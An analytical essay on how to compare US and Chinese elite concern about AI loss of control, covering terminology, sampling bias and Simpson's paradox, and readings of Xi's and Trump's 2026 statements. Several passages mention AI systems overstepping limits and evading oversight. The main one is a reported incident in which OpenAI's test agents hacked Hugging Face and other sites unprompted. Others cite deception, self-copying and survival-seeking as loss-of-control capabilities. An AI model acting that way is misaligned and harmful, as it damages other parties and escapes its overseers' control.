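# Which elites count in comparing US and Chinese concern about AI loss of control

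## What does loss of control mean, and who are the elites being compared?

Leaders, scientists and company executives in the United States and China all talk about keeping artificial intelligence under human control. They are referring, or sometimes only seem to be referring, to the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The two countries build most of the world's most capable AI, so observers often ask which takes the danger more seriously. The answer depends a good deal on who speaks for each country, because a head of state, a computer scientist and a general have different jobs and reasons to speak. It also depends on what the speaker means by "control" and what the observer accepts as a sign of concern.

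The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This is the closest thing to a shared definition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to the panel that advised on the report. The published list includes China but not the United States, although researchers at American universities helped write the report.

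Loss of control in this sense requires three conditions. AI systems must be capable enough to undermine control, for example by hiding what they do, planning over long periods and defeating countermeasures. They must also tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them somewhere with the access and permissions to do harm. Some experts dismiss the risk because they doubt that the abilities will ever arrive, others because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, mostly in laboratory tests, but still fell short of what loss of control would require.

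Loss of control differs from several related worries. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, as in a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign, while remaining in control of it. The two can overlap, since a person could instruct a system to escape oversight. An unreliable product, such as a chatbot that invents a precedent for a legal brief, fails without undermining anyone's ability to switch it off. Governments may also worry about threats to their own rule. A chatbot that prints a forbidden opinion on request may alarm a censor even if its engineers have perfect control over it. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) describes China's first AI regulations, which covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes and required "safety/security evaluations" to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and content that infringed on citizens' rights.

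A break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, helps to show where these lines fall. It took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and on 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, was probably responsible. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous bots hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article lists out-of-control agents as a separate problem from people who use AI to help build bioweapons.

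For the days when the agents ran without anyone at OpenAI understanding what they were doing, OpenAI had lost control of them in the looser, everyday sense. The episode does not meet the strict definition, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew what they were doing. "Misuse" is the wrong word because nobody ordered the attack, and "unreliable" is too weak for programs that break into another company.

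### Anquan, kekong and shikong

Chinese official language uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, gives the example of the UK government renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and crime. The usual Chinese translation uses *anquan* in both names. Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, defines safety as a matter of whether a system harms its surroundings, and security as a matter of whether threats in the surroundings harm the system. Loss of control is mostly a safety issue in this sense. He proposes a separate Chinese term for security, *anbao* (安保), which indicates that engineers still had no settled way to mark the difference in May 2026.

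The ambiguity matters because *anquan* tends to appear near political terms. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) took official policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and scored how much more often pairs of words occur near each other than chance would predict. In the Chinese texts, the word most closely tied to *anquan* was "stability", with a score of 0.242. In the American texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "robustness", at 0.383. Guo and Zhang conclude that the two governments are using the same vocabulary to regulate different things. The scores are limited support for such a strong conclusion, because "evaluation/testing" comes second on the Chinese list at 0.226, almost level with "stability". Word patterns in regulations also reflect how the texts were drafted more than what anyone fears.

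*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", causes more mistakes. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference, notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The word has a long history outside AI. Brookings' *China as a "cyber great power"* (2021) cites leaders of China's industry ministry who argue that foreign telecommunications networks tend not to be "controllable", so China must build its own. Central bank officials speak of "controllable anonymity", which DigiChina explains as control by a central authority, not by the individual.

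In April 2025 the Politburo, the body of senior leaders that runs the Communist Party, held a study session on AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi Jinping called for an AI software and hardware system that is "autonomous, controllable and functioning collaboratively". A reader who knows the Western safety debate could easily mistake this for a demand that autonomous machines stay under human control.

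The Chinese phrase is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), and it appears in a sentence about mastering high-end chips and basic software. China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) translates it more closely as "independent, controllable". In an editor's note to a DigiChina *Forum* on the session, Graham Webster explains *zizhu* as independent of problematic foreign dependencies or interference. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* also reads the sentence as a call for independence from foreign suppliers. So Xi was calling for China to control its own supply of chips and software, not talking about runaway AI.

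The word appears again a few paragraphs later in a different sense. In the full translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi warns of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asks for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". This passage is about risk, but it is unclear which risk. Specialists in the same DigiChina *Forum* disagreed about how much was new. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date, while Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the message had changed. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a consultancy that follows AI safety in China, pointed out that Xi named no technology and no scenario. Sheehan had earlier read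 the stock phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" as mostly about national security and sovereign control. The number of times *kekong* appears is therefore poor evidence of fear, because many of its uses concern industrial policy.

The term *shikong* (失控, "out of control") is the better marker. Arcesati dates Xi's first known use of it to describe AI specifically to his July 2026 speech, though even she doubted that it showed concern about AI systems pursuing their own goals.

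English terms can also mislead. After the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In American official texts since then, the phrase can mean any AI, so how often it appears doesn't measure alarm.

"Human control" is ambiguous in both English and Chinese. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent after the November meeting in Shenzhen. He described an understanding about military decisions, which is a narrower matter than whether anyone could stop an advanced system. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays Xinhua's account, in which Xi asked more generally that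 AI remain "under human control".

### What counts as concern

Concern about loss of control can mean thinking it likely, ranking it high among the problems that need attention, or being willing to give something up to prevent it. People often have one of these kinds of concern without the others. Bengio and colleagues treat the likelihood of loss of control as uncertain and its severity as potentially extreme, so a scientist who thinks it improbable may still rank it near the top. A politician may expect it and do nothing because an election or a rival country seems more pressing.

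VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* collected remarks from November 2026 in which three Americans expressed different kinds of concern. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was judging likelihood when he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, was ranking the problem when she called reining in the AI companies the "top priority in Congress". She also wanted a sacrifice, a pause in advanced development, although most of the burden would fall on companies and not on her. President Trump granted that there was a risk, saying of the technology that "we have to be careful", but he offered no sacrifice to reduce it. He called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed anything that would stifle it.

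Willingness to give something up is the hardest of these to fake, so delaying a product deserves more weight than a speech. China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on the risks of advanced AI, but Sheehan observes that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories and that Chinese officials had another motive for signing, because they feared exclusion from international rule-making. The signature is consistent with real concern but is weak evidence of it. As for how this concern ranks against others, Sheehan found that Chinese leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States, and that policy advisers there like to quote a Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

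### The six groups and where they fail to match

Six elite groups hold most of the influence over national decisions on AI. The main bodies and firms in each are these:

| Group | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Top leaders | The president and his White House staff | Xi Jinping, the Politburo and its Standing Committee |
| Scientific advisers | President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology; National Academies; leading university researchers | Ministries' expert committees; Chinese Academy of Sciences and Chinese Academy of Engineering; leading university researchers |
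| Frontier companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI |
| Legislatures | Congress | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee |
| Civilian regulators and diplomats | Commerce, State and Treasury departments | Cyberspace Administration; National Development and Reform Commission; science, industry and foreign ministries; TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity |
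| Military and security services | Pentagon; intelligence agencies | People's Liberation Army; Ministry of State Security |

Some people belong in two rows. Wu Zhaohui, who represented China at Bletchley, was a vice-minister of science and a former AI researcher. Bessent runs the Treasury and also speaks for the president about meetings with Xi. It makes sense to count each statement under the office from which the person makes it.

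A worse difficulty is that bodies in the same row do different work. Congress can summon witnesses, investigate the executive and pass laws the president dislikes, though it needs two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts, so Trump's opponents will run the investigating committees from January 2027. The National People's Congress has no comparable independence, because it works under the Communist Party's direction and its legislative agenda follows the Party leadership's priorities. Alarm at a congressional hearing may therefore reflect opposition to the president, while a Chinese bill is mostly evidence of what the leadership already wants.

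Company leaders are hard to compare too. Sheehan writes that technology executives often dominate American debates on AI policy, while Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. One exception is Zhipu AI, which in Seoul in May 2024 became the first Chinese company to sign an international set of safety commitments. But how much executives in either country say publicly is weak evidence of how worried they are, since Chinese founders may stay silent for other reasons and American executives also lobby for rules that suit them. Among scientists the imbalance is reversed, as Chinese academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies and often have more influence on policy than their American peers.

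It is unclear which regulators to compare. The show notes to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) describe who is responsible for AI safety as an unanswered question in both systems, and list the Chinese candidates as the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission or "somebody new".

### Main dates

- **November 2023:** China and the United States both sign the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain.
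- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
- **January 2025:** Donald Trump succeeds Joe Biden as president.
- **Spring 2026:** The American company Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos Preview. By July, according to Sinica Podcast, Mythos heads the list of Chinese grievances about AI.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
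- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The arrangements have no enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) stresses.
- **November 2026:** The two leaders meet in Shenzhen on the 19th. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expects a fourth meeting in Miami in December.

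## How does pooling different groups distort the comparison?

Anyone comparing US and Chinese concern about loss of control will probably pool statements, treating several elite groups in each country as one national sample. This works only if both samples contain the same mix of people. If one is mostly scientists and the other mostly officials, some of the difference in concern comes from who is in each sample. This composition effect can be large enough to reverse which country appears more worried.

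### An example with invented scores

Suppose someone could score a person's concern about loss of control from 0 to 100, and each country had only two elite groups, scientists and officials. In this invented example, American scientists average 70 and Chinese scientists 75, while American officials average 30 and Chinese officials 35. The Chinese average is 5 points higher in each group.

A researcher then draws an American sample that is 80% scientists and a Chinese sample that is 80% officials. The American average is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, or 62. The Chinese average is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 35, or 43. Americans appear 19 points more worried, even though Chinese scientists and officials are each more worried than their American counterparts. If the researcher gives the two groups equal weight in both countries, the averages become 50 for the United States and 55 for China, which matches the 5-point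 difference within each group.

Swapping the mix of the two samples exaggerates China's lead instead of reversing it. If 80% of the American sample are officials and 80% of the Chinese sample are scientists, the averages are 38 for the US and 67 for China. That 29-point lead is almost six times the real one.

| Invented scores | United States | China | Who looks more worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 70 | 75 | China by 5 |
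| Officials | 30 | 35 | China by 5 |
| Pooled: US 80% scientists, China 80% officials | 62 | 43 | United States by 19 |
| Pooled: half and half in both | 50 | 55 | China by 5 |
| Pooled: US 80% officials, China 80% scientists | 38 | 67 | China by 29 |

Scientists score 40 points above officials in both countries, and the scientists' share of the two samples differs by 60 percentage points, so the difference in composition shifts the comparison by 24 points (40 × 0.6). This turns a Chinese lead of 5 points into an American lead of 19 if the American sample has more scientists, or a Chinese lead of 29 if the Chinese sample does. A much smaller imbalance can still reverse the result. The United States comes out ahead whenever its share of scientists exceeds China's by more than 12.5 percentage points, for example with 57% against 43%.

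Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real case that also compares two countries. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of known cases that ended in death was higher overall in Italy than in China, but higher in China within every age group. This was possible only because the patients in the two countries differed in age.

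A reversal can't happen if both samples mix the groups in the same proportions, which is why equal weights worked above. It also can't happen if every group in one country scores higher than every group in the other, but the invented scores overlap almost completely, ranging from 30 to 70 in one country and from 35 to 75 in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations that put the probability of a reversal at 3% or less. That figure may not apply to comparisons of American and Chinese views of AI, because the simulations used randomly generated data, while the samples people use for these comparisons are lopsided in fairly predictable ways.

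### Why real samples are lopsided

Much of the American evidence comes from company leaders and from scientists who chose to speak out. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

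There is much less evidence about American officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which covered 690 local officials and the adoption of technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. That survey is little help in judging how White House officials view loss of control.

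The Chinese evidence leans towards official documents and academicians (members of the two national academies). Company founders are mostly missing from it. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes Chinese firms' safety work as real but their public discussion of it as limited. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Lee thinks developers there worry more immediately about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, which could put them out of business. Some of what outsiders know about the ambitions of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, comes from a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 (Thompson 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*).

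*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three researchers who were "among the most vocal on safety issues". This is a sensible way to introduce foreigners to an unfamiliar debate, but the most vocal scientists are a poor guide to the average one, and Americans who sign open letters are similarly unrepresentative. The paper also warns that experts in China generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, though they have more freedom where the leadership has not yet settled on a view. It considers the remarks unlikely to be a show for foreigners, since most come from Chinese-language events with Chinese audiences.

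News articles often compare unlike groups too. A September 2026 New York Times article, which also ran in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), opened with computer scientists in Silicon Valley losing sleep over an AI that nobody can stop. It then turned to Beijing, where the response "could be simple: pull the plug". The article was comparing American computer scientists with the Chinese government.

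Much the same happened when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown that month. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", so America seemed more worried than China. But Lee points out that President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" in the same month. Comparing the two governments shows that neither wanted to slow down.

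The right comparison for Amodei is a Chinese executive. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American firms were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them. That looks like a difference between the countries, although two executives are a tiny sample. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), which reports Xu's remark, also mentions a DeepSeek paper, co-authored by Liang, that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy".

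### Different people in each column

Wasil and Durgin (2024) made an early attempt at a direct comparison in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiling public statements by "major technical and policy leaders" in both countries. They searched in Chinese for the usual term for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), then found further keywords such as "existential risk" and "alignment". For China, they prioritized government officials and academics at institutions that advise the government. For the US, they concentrated on policymakers and statements made to government bodies, such as testimony to Congress.

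They concluded that experts in both countries had expressed concern about AI systems escaping human control. The quotations support this. But sorting the ones they list under "safety and security" by the job of the speaker shows how little the two columns have in common:

| Who made the statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 1 | 4 |
| Company chiefs | 1 | 0 |
| Legislators | 3 | 0 |
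| Standards bodies | 0 | 3 |

Scientists are the only group in both columns. The only scientist in the American column is Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal in Canada who was testifying to a US Senate committee, and the company chief in that column is Amodei. All three Chinese statements from outside academia come from one document by TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee.

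The subjects differ as well. In one passage TC260 tells companies to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, which concerns loss of control, but its other two passages are about illegal or politically forbidden content. In the US, a framework by four senators is mainly about enemies and terrorists misusing AI to build weapons. The statements also come from different years. The Chinese computer scientist Fang Binxing warned in 2020 that AI systems defending their own survival could fight humanity. Amodei and Bengio testified in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject.

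This would matter little if readers treated the collection as a set of examples. Wasil and Durgin describe their method as subjective and "not meant to be systematic or comprehensive", and they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so the sample excludes sceptics. The same search would find alarm in any country with a few alarmed experts, so it can't show which country has more of them or where they hold power. The paper is also dated. When it was written, China had announced no plans for a formal AI safety institute, and Wasil and Durgin warned that the discussion could change quickly.

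### Statements from one side only

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is newer but covers only China. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that has warned about superintelligent AI for many years. It compiled the memo in July 2026 to show that the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures wish "to coordinate on the problem of AI". That aim is reasonable for an organisation that wants an international agreement, and the memo is useful for rebutting the claim that nobody in China cares. It is much weaker evidence of how worried Chinese elites are, because MIRI was looking for encouraging signs.

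The memo has twelve entries. Four quote or describe top leaders, two of them about Xi Jinping, one about Premier Li Qiang and one about Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. Two come from diplomats, one from China's ambassador to the United Nations and one from the foreign ministry. One is the Bletchley Declaration. The other five concern academics and CnAISDA, which MIRI calls China's own AI safety institute, founded in June 2025 and led partly by academics. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears in four of those five.

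MIRI quotes no company executive, legislator, soldier or state security official. It also leaves out the ministries that promote AI in industry and anyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

The strongest warnings in the memo mostly come from the people with the least formal power. Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist in CnAISDA's leadership, warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". By contrast, Li asked for a global governance framework with broad consensus, and Ding warned against reckless competition between countries. Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden was about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Of the four entries on top leaders, only Xi's speech of July 2026 mentions loss of control in general. A reader who concludes from the memo that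 "China" fears extinction is treating Zeng's view as if it were Xi's.

The memo's date also affects what evidence it contains. MIRI's earlier edition, issued in April 2026 before Xi's speech, quotes no top leader on losing control of AI. The closest it comes is a report in The Economist that Xi was taking such concerns seriously, and the July edition drops that report. Neither edition could include the foreign ministry's remark about fearmongering, which came in September.

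A Chinese institute could easily compile the same kind of memo about the United States. It could start with the quotations in Wasil and Durgin's paper, such as Representative Don Beyer's statement that Congress could not afford to ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity. Three pages of such remarks would be accurate but would give a poor idea of the Trump administration's policy.

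### Students in place of office-holders

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing quotations, but their results still depend on who answers. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) covered 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Corvino and Li recruited them through "Treehole", online platforms open only to current students of each university, and paid each participant 3 to 20 yuan.

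The students were optimistic about AI, with 80% agreeing that it would do more good than harm. Only 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed. More students opposed (43%) than supported (35%) a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. They ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, last among the likely causes of human extinction, below nuclear war and pandemics. However, they seemed more concerned when asked to choose the most worrying risk from a list of AI risks. Existential risk received the second-most first choices, after surveillance.

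Corvino and Li concluded that top Chinese students worry less about an existential threat than their "counterparts" in Europe and the United States. But their American figures came from surveys of the general adult population, in which 51% to 61% supported a pause and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. The students are younger than the average adult and had got into the two most selective universities in China, so the comparison mixes nationality with age and education.

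American students would be a better match for the Chinese students. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% of whom agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, about 30 points more than the Harvard students. The gaps between the Chinese students and American adults were smaller, at 16 to 26 points on the pause and 27 on the threat to humanity. The questions and dates differ, so subtracting one gap from the other would not give a reliable result. But much of the apparent national difference could be a difference between elite students and everyone else.

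Joshua Kertzer re-examined experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found a significant difference between the two groups' responses in only 19 of 162 comparisons (Guntermann and Lenz 2022, *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*). His abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many gaps in political attitudes to "basic compositional differences" rather than to the elites' expertise. His work was not about AI, but it is a good reason to check age and education before attributing a gap to nationality or office.

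The survey has two further weaknesses as evidence about elites. Students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have kept to safe answers, although most of the questions were not obviously political. More importantly, none of the students held office. Some will probably run ministries or companies one day, but by then they will have had decades to change their minds. Their answers in 2024 are evidence about possible future elites, but very weak evidence about the people now making decisions in Beijing.

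### Rules for a fair comparison

A fair comparison has to do the following:

1. Match role with role. A company chief belongs beside a company chief and a foreign ministry beside the State Department. If one country offers no evidence for a role, the comparison should leave that space empty and not fill it with whoever is available.
2. Use the same dates. Statements from before and after July 2026 are hard to compare, because the Hugging Face attack and Xi's speech both fell in that month. A statement from 2020 is harder still to set beside one from 2023.
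3. Use the same definition. Passages about forbidden content, terrorists or domestic chips should not count as concern about loss of control, even if the word "safety" or "controllable" appears in them.
4. Use the same kind of evidence. Survey answers go with survey answers, and public speeches with public speeches. A leaked conversation may be more candid than a speech, and delaying a product costs more than either.
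5. Report each group before combining any. A combined score also needs its weights stated. Equal weights are simple, but they treat a professor's worry as equal to a president's, and someone interested in a particular decision would weight each group by its power over that decision.

Deciding what counts as one role takes some judgement. "Chinese officials" are a mixed group. Lee places the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration on the side of control, and the planning and industry ministries on the side of speed, while admitting that the camps overlap. A workable place to stop dividing is where the members of a group do roughly the same job and have similar reasons to speak or keep quiet. Some groups will still be very small, and a few may have only two or three usable statements from each country.

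## Do the top leaders differ?

The top leaders are the easiest group to match, because one person in each country makes the final decisions. For most of 2026 Xi Jinping sounded more worried about loss of control than Donald Trump did. Xi named the danger in a public speech in July, while Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" in September. In 2024, however, Joe Biden was the American president, and his officials travelled to Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. At that time, nobody outside China knew of a speech in which Xi had talked about AI getting out of control. Xi and Trump also differ less if they are judged more by what they do than by what they say, since neither has given up much to reduce the risk.

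### Xi's words in 2026

On 30 January the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", which include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI (AI that runs robots and other machines). State media summarised the session the next day. Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026) reports that Xi asked officials to "prevent related risks" without naming any. The Chinese summary was just as vague, and CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) translates the same phrase as "guard against related risks".

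The full speech came out about four months later in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. In *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Planning ahead for and developing future industries"), Xi (2026) told officials to prepare for new kinds of risk. The first he listed was *jishu shikong* (技术失控), or technology getting out of control, followed by ethical failures and the abuse of data. The January summaries left this out.

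The phrase is still weak evidence of concern about AI in particular, because Xi was discussing a group of industries and an engineered microbe can also get out of control. Editors may also have changed the text before they printed it. By then Anthropic had unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, so wording that looks like a January warning could be a reaction to events that spring.

Xi addressed China's leading scientists in Beijing on 8 July. Most of the speech was about self-reliance, talent and research funding, and risk came in the last of its six points. He told the scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of technologies such as AI was "becoming increasingly apparent", according to the translation in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*. The consultancy Trivium China saw this as an escalation, and its *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI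 risks* (2026) describes a change of tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

One phrase is weak evidence for that conclusion. Xi implied that some harm was already visible but did not identify it. His remedies were ethical guidelines, monitoring, emergency response and better protection for critical facilities, which would apply to a cyberattack or a laboratory accident as well as to runaway AI. The official English summary, Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), is even milder. It leaves out the sword, and in it he asks only that science and technology "maintain security and controllability".

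Nine days later, Xi went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The official bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), includes the question "How to get along with thinking machines?" He called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he spoke of the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*shikong* in Chinese), this time referring to AI alone.

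He seems more worried in some passages of the Chinese version and in others of the English. In Chinese, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their means of preventing loss of control. The English version of this is somewhat less urgent. Elsewhere, the English makes him sound more cautious than he was. He said in Chinese that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, but the English version says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

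The Hugging Face attack probably did not prompt the warning, because OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until three days after the speech.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that the development of AI "is always under human control", as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports. He put AI first among the subjects he wanted to discuss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). But IANS's *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping place superintelligence and human control over AI* points out that he did not specify any rules or safeguards.

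The line about human control was also almost three years old. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, proposed in October 2023, already asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026) reports that, in China's own account of the private talks in September, Xi instead told Trump that they could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi returned to the phrase about human control.

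The new term in 2026 was *shikong*, which appeared once in a text about technology in general and once in a speech about AI. The rest was mostly older language that Xi used more often and in more prominent places.

### Three readings of the July speech

Rebecca Arcesati, Xiaomeng Lu and Kendra Schaefer commented on the Shanghai speech in DigiChina's forum. They agreed that AI risk had risen on the leadership's agenda, or at least in its rhetoric, but each noticed something different.

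Xi has referred to AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks come from the AI system itself, such as a flaw in its design, while secondary risks come from its effects on the world. A leader worried only about criminals using AI would have little reason to mention inherent risks, so Arcesati thinks the phrase could reflect a growing worry about unpredictable systems.

She also gives a reason for doubt. A day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal ran an essay that defined human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. People could lose control in that sense by leaving too many decisions to software, even if no machine disobeyed an order. If Xi had this in mind, he was worried more about people depending on AI than about AI escaping their control.

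Lu, who follows technology at the consultancy Eurasia Group, paid more attention to where in his remarks Xi raised the risks. She writes that Chinese leaders used to mention safety last or only out of duty, but Xi gave it a prominent place. She attributes the change to improvements in Chinese models. While those models lagged, officials saw the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models as distant. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, she argues, a government that wants to lead the world on AI has to engage with worries that other countries share. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

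The setting supports Lu's point about leadership. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes how China came to use a Shanghai technology fair to promote its global ambitions. Xi appeared there for the first time, and China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding countries. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes. He had good reason to sound responsible in front of foreign governments, but that does not explain why he had raised similar worries with Chinese scientists nine days earlier, or why a Party journal had already printed the word *shikong* for Chinese officials.

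Schaefer, of Trivium China, focused more on what the government would do next. She noticed that Xi had renewed his support for open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, even though more capable models are more dangerous to release this way. She expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Her reading is the easiest to check. New tests of whether models deceive their users or copy themselves would suggest that Xi's words about loss of control had practical consequences. If the new rules mainly cover political content or technology leaks, they would provide little evidence about his fear of loss of control.

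None of the three concludes that Xi fears a superintelligence with goals of its own.

### Trump's orders and posts

Trump's record is harder to summarise because his official acts and social media posts often conflict. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he revoked the executive order on AI that Biden had signed in October 2023. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Its definition of high-risk models included those that could evade human control through deception, an explicit reference to loss of control almost three years before Xi's. On 23 January, Trump signed a new order that made American dominance in AI the goal.

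In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. The Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* describes parts of the administration as "spooked" by the latest models, and reports that they reversed course over the summer to support a loose federal framework for releasing them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured modest, voluntary guardrails, while others in Trump's team disagreed about how much to regulate and whether to negotiate with China. The change of policy may therefore reflect the views of Bessent and his allies more than Trump's.

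Trump's own posts in September were much more dismissive. He called concern about the dangers of AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection anyone needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also complained about a conspiracy against "AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, and ended with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These posts mixed up at least two subjects, since many Americans who oppose data centres are not thinking about runaway AI. So "hoax" is weak evidence of how likely Trump thinks loss of control is. The posts are better evidence that he ranks it well below beating China.

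On the morning of the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Department of Justice can prosecute people and companies after they break the law. That is a reasonable answer to misuse but a bad one to loss of control, where there may be nobody to deter and no way to undo the damage. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* contrasts his statement with Xi's remarks, where it finds "some openness to setting boundaries".

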